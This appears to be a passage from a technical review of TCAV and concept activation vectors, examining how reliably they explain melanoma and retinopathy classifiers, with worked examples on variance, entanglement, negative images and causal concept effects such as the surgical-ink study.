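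A score can be statistically significant and still be close to the baseline. Suppose 500 runs give an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5 and passes the test, even though an average of only 52% of the melanomas have a positive sensitivity. If every run uses the same positive images, the test also doesn't show whether another dermatologist's examples of irregular vessels would give the same result.

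The result can also depend on the layer. For *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, with solid red squares as one class. The TCAV score suggested that crosses counted in favour of this class at one layer and against it at another. The linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so poor vectors are not an obvious explanation. Across all the concepts and classes tested, half the layers indicated one direction and half the other in 5.5% of cases for the synthetic pictures and 2.1% for a photograph classifier. At least a quarter of the layers conflicted with the rest in 23% and 14% of cases respectively. The researchers suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

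### Variation between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, even at a fixed layer. The score varies because each run uses a different random sample of negative images, which gives a slightly different vector. In the example above, a second run might produce the CAV (0.28, 0.96), for which all five sensitivities are positive and the score is 1. A third run might produce (0.96, 0.28), for which melanomas C and E have negative sensitivities and the score is 0.6.

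Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. They confirmed this on photographs, tables, text and combinations of images and text, training 50 vectors at each sample size from 10 to 300. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the difference mainly to borderline images, whose gradient is almost at right angles to the CAV. The sensitivity of such an image is close to zero, so even a small difference between two CAVs can change its sign. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the sign remains random at any sample size. If it is small but not zero, the sign will stabilize with enough images, though this may take more images than are available. They recommend averaging the scores of several runs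 with modest samples, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

### Scores of exactly 0 or 1 at the last layer

Many image classifiers end with average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over all positions in the grid, and a linear head, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. If a researcher applies TCAV to the layer just before the pooling, every run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1.

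This follows from the formula for the sensitivity. With only pooling and a linear head left, the logit is

hₖ = wₖ · a + cₖ

where a holds the channel averages, wₖ the weights for class k and cₖ a constant. When a value in some channel increases by one unit, the logit changes by that channel's weight divided by the number of positions. That rate is the same for every image, because the weights are fixed after training. All images therefore have the same gradient, the same sensitivity and the same sign. If the sensitivity is positive, the score is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

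Suppose the shared gradient for melanoma is (0.5, −0.2). With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), every melanoma has a sensitivity of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, and the score is 1. With the CAV (0.28, 0.96) from another run, every melanoma has a sensitivity of 0.140 − 0.192 = −0.052, and the score is 0.

An average of 0.9 over 20 runs then means that the melanoma logit rose along 18 of the 20 vectors, not, as it usually would, that 90% of melanomas have a positive sensitivity. Random vectors also score 0 or 1 at such a layer, so a single score of 1 is no evidence of anything. If all 20 runs agree, the scores have no variance, so the t-test would require dividing by zero.

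The result applies to logits. If a researcher uses the probability of melanoma instead, all images still share one sign when there are only two possible diagnoses. With three or more, the signs can differ because the probability depends on all the logits.

Ilyosbekov (2025), in *MelanomaNet*, learned vectors at a layer of this kind. The network averages its last activations into 1,280 values, and a single linear layer turns these into the logits for eight skin diagnoses. Ilyosbekov describes the TCAV score as a share of images but reports signed values for individual lesions, several of them far outside the range from 0 to 1. For one melanoma, the values were +5.32 for large diameter, −0.33 for irregular border, −0.74 for multiple colours and −2.77 for asymmetry. Dermatologists regard all four as signs of melanoma, so three of the values have the wrong sign. If the values are sensitivities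 of the melanoma logit, they would be the same for every image because the final layer is linear, and they would describe the network's weights rather than this lesion. Ilyosbekov cautions that the explanations can't guarantee that the model's internal reasoning follows clinical logic.

### Replacing the yes-or-no votes

In the standard score, each image casts a vote of 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 if it isn't, however uncertain the sign may be. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace this with a vote that can take any value between 0 and 1. In the version they recommend for a whole class, the score is the average over all images of

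Φ(κ × S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of the image's sensitivity across CAVs trained on newly drawn probe sets. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns −1 into 0.16, 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.84. κ controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. When κ is very large, every vote is close to 0 or 1 and the method becomes ordinary TCAV. When κ is 1, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, if the estimates are normally distributed and there was no prior reason to expect either sign.

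Suppose each coordinate of the CAV in the five-melanoma example varies independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of a sensitivity is then 0.5 times the length of the gradient. For melanoma A, this is 0.5, so the vote is Φ(0.6/0.5), or 0.88. The other votes are 0.81 for B, 0.36 for C, 0.98 for D and 0.75 for E, and the score is about 0.76, compared with 0.8 under ordinary TCAV. At the last layer, all images share the gradient (0.5, −0.2), so every vote is 0.70 and the score is also 0.70, while ordinary TCAV would give 1.

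These votes measure how certain the sign is, not how strong the effect is. Melanoma D has a smaller sensitivity than A but a higher vote, because D's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the CAV. If melanoma C's gradient were ten times as long, its sensitivity and the standard deviation would both be ten times as large, but its vote would still be 0.36. So this version of α-TCAV is no better than the original at showing how much weight a classifier gives irregular vessels.

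Schnoor and colleagues also disagree with the advice to average several runs. Splitting a fixed supply of images into smaller sets makes each vector noisier, which moves the average score towards 0.5. Suppose an image has a weak positive sensitivity, and a vector trained on 400 probe images gets its sign right 98% of the time. Five vectors trained on 80 of those images each get the sign right only 81% of the time, so the image's average vote falls from 0.98 to 0.81. They recommend training one vector on all the images and using soft votes, and show that one choice of κ gives the same expected score as averaging several runs, with no larger variance.

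They tested this on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the probe images in each setting. Soft votes with that choice of κ had the lowest variance of the methods compared, but the ranking of the attributes hardly changed. α-TCAV therefore mainly affects how much confidence a score indicates, and a researcher who used ordinary TCAV on clear-cut concepts would probably have reached the same conclusions. Soft votes also cannot correct a vector that partly represents something other than its concept.

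### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues first checked TCAV on photograph classifiers for which they could separately estimate how much the classifier relied on a feature. They then applied it to a classifier that graded retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most advanced form). Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from signs such as microaneurysms (small bulges in the retinal vessels) and scars from laser treatment, and different signs are prominent at different levels.

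For this classifier, Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs, whose negative examples are images of related concepts instead of random images. The vector for microaneurysms, for example, therefore captures what distinguishes them from other signs of the disease.

For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a sign they don't. For level 1, the scores only partly matched doctors' associations. The score for microaneurysms was high, as expected, but so was the score for HMA, a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The classifier also often graded level 1 images as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on HMA at level 1.

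Kim and colleagues regard the high HMA score as consistent with the classifier's tendency to grade level 1 images too high. But a high score for level 1 means that a movement towards HMA usually raises the level 1 logit, which by itself makes a grade of level 1 more likely. The movement would lead to overgrading only if it raised the level 2 logit by more, and TCAV scores don't measure the size of the change. The study does show that TCAV results can contradict the textbook, so the method doesn't guarantee agreement in other cases. The comparison relied on a single expert.

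### Regression concept vectors

A CAV requires a yes-or-no label for each probe image, but some medical features are matters of degree. Graziani and colleagues therefore replaced the classification step with regression, as Lucieri and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. Each probe image comes with a measurement, such as the average area of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample, so no one has to choose a cutoff for "large" nuclei. The researcher then looks for the vector v and number b that make v · o(x) + b as close as possible to the measurements. The vector v, called the regression concept vector, is the direction in which the measured quantity increases, and the researcher can calculate sensitivities along it as before.

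Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that detects breast cancer in microscope slides, and later to one that grades retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early. The method suits both tasks because software can measure the cell nuclei in the slides and the blood vessels in the retina.

Lucieri and colleagues decided against regression for skin lesions because dermoscopic concepts are "hardly quantifiable". Some features are easier to quantify than others, though. Ilyosbekov's program, for example, measures asymmetry by reflecting one half of the lesion onto the other and calculating the area that doesn't overlap, and it counts the colours that each cover more than 5% of the lesion. Irregular vessels would be much harder to measure because experts often disagree about where they are.

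### The skin lesion classifier

The study closest to the claim about dermatologists is by Lucieri and colleagues (2020). They analysed an Inception v4 network trained on 9,640 images to distinguish nevi, melanomas and seborrheic keratoses. It was one of seven networks that the RECOD laboratory had combined for the 2017 competition, so the laboratory's competition result is for the combination, not for this network alone.

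To learn the concepts, Lucieri and colleagues used the 823 melanomas and nevi in Derm7pt. They trained 20 CAVs per concept at one layer, mixed_6h, using different random splits of the images and balancing the numbers of positives and negatives. They used whole dermoscopic images, whereas Kim and colleagues had often used pictures from other sources. All the linear classifiers were more accurate than a random baseline, though the researchers concede that the accuracies "might not seem very high".

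The table shows the direction of each result. "Up" means a TCAV score above 0.5, and "down" means a score below 0.5.

| Concept | Positive images in Derm7pt | Nevus logit | Melanoma logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | 335 | Up | Down |
| Atypical pigment network | 216 | Down | Up |
| Regular streaks | 96 | Up | Down |
| Irregular streaks | 237 | Down | Up |
| Regular dots and globules | 300 | Up | Down |
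| Irregular dots and globules | 390 | Down | Up |
| Regression structures | 233 | Down | Up |
| Blue-whitish veil | 182 | Down | Up |

Every direction agrees with the textbook, but the row for regular streaks is the least certain. Lucieri and colleagues list regular streaks among the features that favour nevus, but also write that streaks in general have a "stronger negative influence" on the nevus class than regular streaks do, which suggests that both were negative.

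They repeated the analysis with vectors from PH2, leaving out concepts whose linear classifier was less than 55% accurate. The directions of the effects again matched the textbook. Among the concepts labelled only in PH2, asymmetry along two axes and the presence of three or more colours both raised the melanoma logit.

The results for seborrheic keratosis are harder to interpret. Although these growths are benign, the concepts influenced their logit much as they influenced the melanoma logit, except that the pigment network in general counted against seborrheic keratosis. Lucieri and colleagues cite an earlier study that found network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas in some seborrheic keratoses. This may explain the similarity, but the concept vectors might also partly represent whatever makes a lesion look unlike an ordinary nevus.

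To test for significance, the researchers trained 50 random CAVs, each on 1,000 randomly labeled images from a public archive, excluding melanomas and nevi. Almost all the differences between the concept vectors' scores and the random vectors' scores were significant, which shows that the concept vectors aren't arbitrary directions. But because the random vectors came from images that were neither melanomas nor nevi, the test doesn't show that the concept vectors work better than a vector that merely separates the two. A stricter baseline would use the same Derm7pt images and give each random group as many melanomas as the group it replaces.

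By themselves, these results show only that the direction of the network's sensitivity, at the layer tested, agrees with the textbook. The eight results for melanoma aren't independent, because melanomas tend to have the irregular features and nevi the regular ones. A vector that mostly separated the two diagnoses would move the melanoma logit in the expected direction whatever concept it was labeled with, and all eight results could agree with the textbook for that one reason. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, when all eight would agree by chance only once in 256 times.

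Lucieri and colleagues covered five of the seven checklist criteria, leaving out vascular structures and irregular pigmentation. Nicolson and colleagues included regular and irregular vascular structures when they trained their own melanoma classifier, which had an AUC of 0.91. As a group, the atypical and irregular concepts had high TCAV scores for melanoma, much as a dermatologist would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the scores for the medical concepts were not meaningful, because they had no confidence that the vectors represented the features they were labeled with.

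## Whether a concept vector stands for the feature it is named after

A concept vector is named after the label on its probe set, but computing the vector does not test whether it represents the named feature. If the label is "irregular vascular structures", the linear classifier may separate the images by the vessels, the surrounding pigment, or both.

Nicolson and colleagues studied three properties of concept vectors that can make their names misleading. Vectors for the same concept in different layers can be inconsistent, meaning that they affect the network differently. A vector can be entangled, meaning that it also represents another concept. It can also be spatially dependent, meaning that it represents the concept only in one part of the image. Entanglement is the most serious of these problems for the claim about dermatologists.

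### A vessel vector that scores 1 when vessels have no effect

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one for vessels and one for pigmentation, and the melanoma logit depends only on pigmentation. The logit's gradient is then (0, 1) for every image. A vector for vessels alone would be (1, 0), and the logit's sensitivity along it would be zero for every melanoma.

But suppose the lesions with irregular vessels in the probe set also tend to have uneven pigmentation, and the linear classifier learns the vector (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is now 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for every melanoma. The TCAV score for "vessels" is therefore 1.0, the maximum, even though changing the vessels alone would not affect the logit.

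Comparing the score with those of random vectors would not reveal the mistake. Each new draw of negative images might tilt the vector slightly more or less towards pigmentation, but the score would be 1.0 every time. Even the vector (0.995, 0.1), which is less than 6 degrees from the vessel axis, scores 1.0, because TCAV counts signs and ignores sizes. Real gradients vary between images and have thousands of coordinates, so a small overlap will usually distort the score less than it does here.

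Entanglement can also hide an effect. The table shows what the vector (0.8, 0.6) gives for three different classifiers.

| What the melanoma logit responds to | Gradient | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation only | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Vessels only | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Vessels raise it, pigmentation lowers it | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 | 0 |

The first two classifiers get the same score, although only one of them uses vessels. The third classifier uses vessels but scores 0.

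### Entanglement in a network with known rules

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of synthetic pictures, to study entanglement where the right answer is known. Each picture contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. They trained networks on three versions of the set that differ only in how the colour red is associated with triangles. In the first, every combination is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but they can also be blue or green. In the third, all triangles are red and nothing else is.

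The cosine similarity between two concept vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity between the red and triangle vectors was not positive in the first version, and was small but positive when only triangles could be red. When red and triangles always occurred together, it was close to the similarity between repeated vectors for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so a vector named "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

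Nicolson and colleagues then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. When all combinations were equally likely, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, red also had a high score. But the network made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers concluded that it was unlikely to be using red.

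The perfect record includes striped triangles of other colours, so the network can recognise striped triangles without red. Red may still contribute, though. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so the network could have learned to raise the logit a little for red stripes without making errors. A picture of a red striped square, which never occurs in the training data, would be a better test than the TCAV score, which can't distinguish a small effect of red from none. A melanoma classifier would be harder to check because no one has the rules to compare it against, whereas this network's designers wrote the rules themselves.

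### Different layers and different places

Two vectors from different layers are consistent, in Nicolson and colleagues' definition, if they have the same effect on the rest of the network. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers and a the activations at the earlier one. Then v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every image,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

The researchers proved that this requires f to be a linear function plus a function that repeats with period v₁, which a trained network is unlikely to compute. For example, ReLU is a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 gives −2, which leaves the output at 0, so no single v₂ can match both changes.

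That standard is strict, and vectors can fail it without producing contradictory TCAV scores. The reported consistency scores imply that, for the average combination of concept and class, about 92% of layers fell on the same side of the baseline for the synthetic pictures and 93% for a photograph classifier. The exceptions can still mislead. Stripes had no apparent influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in the earlier layers tested but a positive influence near the end of the network, even though the linear classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate at all of these layers.

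Nicolson and colleagues also generated pictures that match a given vector as closely as possible. For "car", the early layers gave box-like shapes and the later ones gave recognisable sections of cars. A vector for irregular vessels might similarly stand for red lines at one layer and, at another, for their arrangement, which is what a dermatologist cares about.

Spatial dependence is easier to check. When a layer's activations form a grid, the vector has a block of numbers for each position. The researcher calculates the length of each block and maps the results. Parts of the image where the length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the score. When Nicolson and colleagues used probe images with red objects only on the left, the map showed large values roughly where the objects had been.

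This property can show that a network has learned that position matters. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often didn't differ significantly from the baseline. The property can also be used to check vectors in dermoscopy. The lesion is usually in the centre of the picture, so a vector for a lesion feature should be strongest there. A map that passes this check still doesn't show which lesion feature the vector stands for.

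### The melanoma classifier

Yan and colleagues used concept vectors in a 2023 paper on skin cancer diagnosis, but their images were not public. Nicolson and colleagues built a similar case from public data to show how their checks would have affected the conclusions. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on everyday photographs, to separate melanoma from everything else in the ISIC 2019 collection of skin images. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on held-out images.

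The concepts came from Derm7pt, which labels each medical feature as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical) or absent. The researchers added three concepts they labelled by hand: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. These are possible confounders, properties of the photograph that could be associated with melanoma without being signs of it. They used 70 images per concept and 30 random seeds, giving 30 vectors per concept.

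The linear classifiers for the medical concepts did barely better than chance when the negatives were random images, so the researchers tried again with negatives in which the feature was labelled absent.

| Concepts | Negative images | Accuracy on held-back images |
|---|---|---|
| Medical features | Random | 50–65% |
| Medical features | Feature labelled absent | 60–75% |
| Dark corners, dark borders, rulers | Random | 80–90% |

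Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the confounders did better because they are simpler. For common features, scores were probably also lower because many of the random negatives contained the feature. Irregular dots and globules, for example, occur in 390 (47%) of the 823 melanomas and nevi in Derm7pt. If random negatives contain them equally often, even a perfect detector would score only about 76%, because its correct detections in nearly half of the negatives would count as errors. This can't explain the poor results for irregular vessels, which are much rarer.

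The TCAV scores initially looked good. Melanoma scores were high for the irregular and atypical features, scores for many medical features agreed across layers, and scores for the confounders were often not significant. Nicolson and colleagues write that this gives "some evidence that it operates similar to human experts".

The researchers then compared the vectors with each other. Regular and irregular vascular structures have opposite meanings, so they expected the two vectors to point in opposite directions, or at least to be less similar to each other than to the vectors for other concepts. With "absent" negatives, the vector for regular vascular structures was instead most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures (0.11), and had zero or negative similarity with every other concept. Other pairs of opposites often showed the same pattern. It disappeared with random negatives,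 so the researchers suspect that the paired vectors were similar because they shared a set of negative images. They concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, because one had poor accuracy and the other didn't seem to represent the concepts in its labels.

### Why the scores looked like expertise

Three findings supported the favourable interpretation: the directions were right, the layers agreed, and the confounders seemed unimportant. Here, as in Lucieri and colleagues' study, the directions are weak evidence because vectors that mostly separate melanomas from nevi would also produce them.

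Agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because every layer's vector comes from the same labelled images. Nicolson and colleagues regard it as a repeated significance test, but if the lesions with irregular vessels also have uneven pigment, the pigment can influence the vector at every layer. Changing the set of negatives also altered how the vectors related to each other and raised their accuracy, yet the scores looked much the same. This suggests that the scores reflected what the vectors had in common more than what was specific to each feature.

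The results for the confounders changed when the researchers improved the vectors. The original vector for dark borders was strongest at the top of the image, which suggested a bias in the examples. After the researchers randomly flipped the probe images, accuracy rose and the confounders' scores became significant at more layers. The new scores gave weak evidence that the classifier was sensitive to dark corners. Rulers counted towards melanoma at one layer and against it at another, and the accuracies of the two sets of vectors differed by less than one percentage point. The earlier lack of significance therefore did not show that the classifier ignored these confounders.

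### How negative images shape a vector

Is a similarity of 0.11 enough to reject the vessel vectors? The answer depends on what the negative images contribute. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, worked this out for vectors calculated as the difference between two averages, a simpler alternative to training a linear classifier. If μ₊ is the mean activation of images with the concept and μ₋ the mean of the negatives, the expected vector is

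μ₊ − μ₋

The negative examples affect the vector exactly as much as the positive ones. The researchers also showed that ridge regression, a common way of fitting a linear classifier, gives nearly the same direction when the two sets are equal in size and the penalty on large weights is strong. They also showed that someone can adjust a vector to push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1.

Suppose a layer has one coordinate for the presence of vessels and another for their irregularity. Lesions without vessels average (0, 0), those with regular vessels (1, −0.9) and those with irregular vessels (1, 0.9). If the negatives are lesions without vessels, the concept vectors for regular and irregular vessels are (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81), or about 0.105, close to what Nicolson and colleagues found. Yet each vector is exactly the difference between the averages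 of its positives and negatives.

The vectors for regular and irregular vessels can therefore have a positive similarity without either being faulty, because "absent" negatives make the presence of vessels part of both. This overlap is still a problem when testing irregular vessels in particular. If the logit rose with vessels of any shape, the gradient would be (1, 0), and both vectors would score 1.0. Dermatologists don't reason that way, since many harmless lesions have visible vessels.

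Using regular vessels as the negatives would remove what regular and irregular vessels share. The expected vector would be (1, 0.9) − (1, −0.9) = (0, 1.8), which is irregularity alone. Kim and colleagues used this kind of relative vector for retinal disease. Derm7pt has few vessel cases, though, so the vector would be estimated from a small sample.

Nicolson and colleagues' final judgement seems right, but the low accuracy is a better reason for it than the similarity of 0.11. The judgement applies to the explanation, not the classifier. The classifier may well use irregular vessels, but we can't determine from these vectors whether it does.

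A concept vector also depends on the positive images. According to Wenkmann and Garreau's review of earlier work, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different probe sets. The explanation of a network can therefore change with the researcher's choice of images. However, Lucieri and colleagues found the same directions of effect with Derm7pt and PH2, which is mildly reassuring for the features that both datasets label, though these do not include vessels.

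### What accuracy does and does not establish

Researchers often judge a concept vector by how well it separates held-out images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested that practice by training vectors on images that did not contain the concept. They did this for 148 kinds of object, using a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs. For "horse", they first trained a linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses until it had mistaken 50 of them for horse images, then trained a second linear classifier with those 50 mistakes as the positives.

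On real images of the concepts, the ordinary vectors had an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 74% for the vectors trained without images of their concept. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was 0.62. The similarity between "sink" and "toilet", different objects that often appear in the same room, was 0.44.

The researchers infer that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, features that help to predict the concept but aren't part of it, such as a field behind a horse. The experiment doesn't measure how much. The second vector was trained on images selected using the first, so some similarity between the two was inevitable. But the result does show that a vector can reach 74% accuracy without a single example of the concept. The medical vectors in the melanoma study reached 60% to 75%. The tasks are different, so the figures aren't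 directly comparable, but accuracies in that range aren't enough to show that a vector represents the vessels.

### Classifiers trained to detect a known feature

A more direct check applies TCAV to classifiers whose target is known. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 such control classifiers on dermoscopic images, four each for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression. For the vessel classifiers, for example, they paired images with high and low vessel labels that matched on the other six checklist features and on whether the lesion was a melanoma. The labels came from another network rather than from dermatologists.

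TCAV passed if the target had the highest average score of all the concepts, and differed significantly from random vectors, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers, including three of the four vessel classifiers but only two of the four pigmentation classifiers. Four of the five failures were on vision transformers, a newer type of network, and in those four TCAV never recovered the target. The pass rate is encouraging for vessels, but a pass only requires the target to come first, so other concepts could have high scores too.

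An earlier pair of controls shows that a concept vector can pass a test without representing the feature it is named after. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to separate images with the highest and lowest labels for blue-whitish veil, without matching the other features. Almost no image had a clear veil, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label. They differed by 1.22 in the vessel label. TCAV nevertheless reported veil as the main concept. Its probe images were chosen using the same labels as the training groups and had the same confounding, so the "veil" vector matched the "veil" classifier even though neither had much to do with veils.

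The researchers also trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, for which no concept should matter much. Its largest TCAV effect was 83% as large as the typical largest effect for real melanoma classifiers. They ran TCAV on only this one shuffled classifier, not on the 17 others they trained later. TCAV's ranking of concepts was also unstable. Between melanoma classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, the average rank correlation was 0.318 (1 would mean identical rankings). These classifiers may rely on somewhat different features, but the image-editing method in the same study gave 0.883 for the same comparison.

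### Proposed repairs

The simplest fixes are to use more random images and to average over several runs, which both reduce the variation caused by random sampling. Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend calculating each vector as a difference of means, which gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. But more images and runs don't remove entanglement. If vessels and pigmentation tend to appear together in the probe set, more random images will only give a more precise estimate of the mixed vector (0.8, 0.6).

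*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses disagreement between layers with a more elaborate method, which combines the vectors from all layers into one. It compresses each layer's vector to a common length and trains a small network to bring together vectors for the same concept while keeping them apart from random ones. Another network merges the results, and GCAV then converts the merged vector back into a version for each layer before calculating TCAV scores.

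In GoogleNet, merging reduced the standard deviation across layers of the TCAV score for "dotted" in zebras from 0.218 to 0.019. This drop is expected, because the merging network is trained to reduce differences in TCAV scores between layers. Merging also changed some average scores. For "zigzagged" in zebras, the average fell from 0.647 to 0.503, which turns an apparent positive influence into none. There was no independent record of what GoogleNet uses, so it is unclear which score is right. If different layers represent different aspects of a concept, the merged score may also hide a real difference. He and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of everyday photographs, not medical images. If the vectors being merged all contain pigmentation, merging would not remove it.

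Post-hoc methods try to remove entanglement after the network has been trained. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes making correlated concept vectors orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. The simplest way is to subtract the part of one vector that lies along another. If the pigmentation vector is (0, 1), subtracting 0.6 times that vector from (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.8, 0), which points along the vessel axis and correctly gives a sensitivity of zero.

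Subtracting the pigmentation component from the vessel vector works only if the pigmentation vector is correct. Suppose it is entangled too, and the researcher has learned (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the vessel vector, (0.8, 0.6), is 0.96. Subtracting 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.224, −0.168), or (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. The logit still depends only on pigmentation, so every sensitivity is now −0.6, and vessels appear to count against melanoma in every image. The vessel score is as wrong as before, even though the two vectors are now orthogonal. The method also can't remove something that has no vector, such as surgical ink that no one labelled.

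Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest judging vectors by more than accuracy, for example by whether they respond to the part of the image that contains the concept. They found that vectors agreed better with the intended concept when training took account of the concept's location and treated it the same way in every position. People can outline a horse and compare the outline with the area the vector responds to, but a dermatologist's outline of linear irregular vessels would be a much less certain standard because experts so rarely mark the same area.

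## Testing a classifier by changing the feature in the image

Even a vector that represented irregular vessels perfectly would not show whether a melanoma classifier uses them on real lesions. A TCAV score describes how the output would respond to a small, hypothetical change inside the network. A more direct test is to change only the vessels in the image and see whether the melanoma score changes.

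### Association and effect

Suppose a classifier's melanoma logit is 1 for lesions with uneven pigmentation and −1 for all others, regardless of their vessels, and that 80% of lesions with irregular vessels have uneven pigmentation, compared with 20% of lesions without them. The average logit is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 for lesions with irregular vessels and −0.6 for the rest. Lesions with irregular vessels have a higher average logit, but erasing the vessels from an image would leave its logit unchanged.

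Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed measuring the effect instead of the association. For a concept C and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is the average over images I, and "do" means making the concept present or absent while leaving the other concepts unchanged. Without the "do", the formula gives the association, which is the average output for images that happen to have the concept minus the average for images that don't. In the example above, the association is 1.2 logits and the causal concept effect is 0.

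Goyal and colleagues compared these measures on pictures of a single coloured bar, where they could recolour the bar without changing anything else. The networks had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the researchers varied how well colour predicted orientation in the training data.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of recolouring | Association | TCAV score |
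|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network in the top row did not use colour, yet colour had a TCAV score of 0.76. Goyal and colleagues also describe a network trained on images in which 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. This network did not use colour either, but its TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the same as for the network in the bottom row, which relied heavily on colour.

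The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, and Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. Irregular vessels raise this problem because they can be removed from an image in more than one way. Erasing them tests whether the classifier responds to having irregular vessels rather than none, while replacing them with regular vessels tests whether it responds to the irregularity, which is closer to what the seven-point checklist scores.

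### Surgical ink

Some features are easy to change without software. For example, surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 lesions (107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas) with and without such markings and ran the pictures through a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They also cropped the ink out of the pictures.

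| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The classifier correctly classified 90 of the 107 nevi as benign when the images had no ink, but only 49 when ink was present. The AUC fell much less than the specificity, probably because ink raised the scores of both nevi and melanomas. That would push many nevi over the threshold while preserving much of the ranking.

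Comparing the same lesion with and without ink gives strong evidence that this classifier's output depended on ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images had markings more often than nevi did, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The results on cropped images are harder to interpret because the classifier did better on them than on the images without ink. Cropping must have changed something besides the ink, perhaps by removing the surrounding skin.

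### Editing images with a generative model

Researchers cannot add irregular vessels to a patient's skin, so to change a dermoscopic feature they need a program that generates realistic images. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers. A decoder network then rebuilds the image from that list and a separate input that indicates whether the concept is present. After training, the researchers can switch that input while keeping the list fixed.

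The researchers changed the concept in two ways. They either had the decoder generate a pair of new images from a list of random numbers, one with the concept and one without it, or encoded a real image and switched the concept in it. To check the results, they pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, so that they knew its true effect on a classifier. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained the object, the true effect was 0.694. Generated pairs gave an estimate of 0.651, but edited photographs gave only 0.345.

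A generative model learns from images in which features occur together. If lesions with irregular vessels usually have uneven pigmentation, a generator may add uneven pigmentation whenever it adds vessels. A concept vector for vessels can become entangled with pigmentation for the same reason. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a model that draws cars when someone asks for bicycles. The classifier responds to everything that such an edit changes, so its response doesn't isolate the effect of the named feature.

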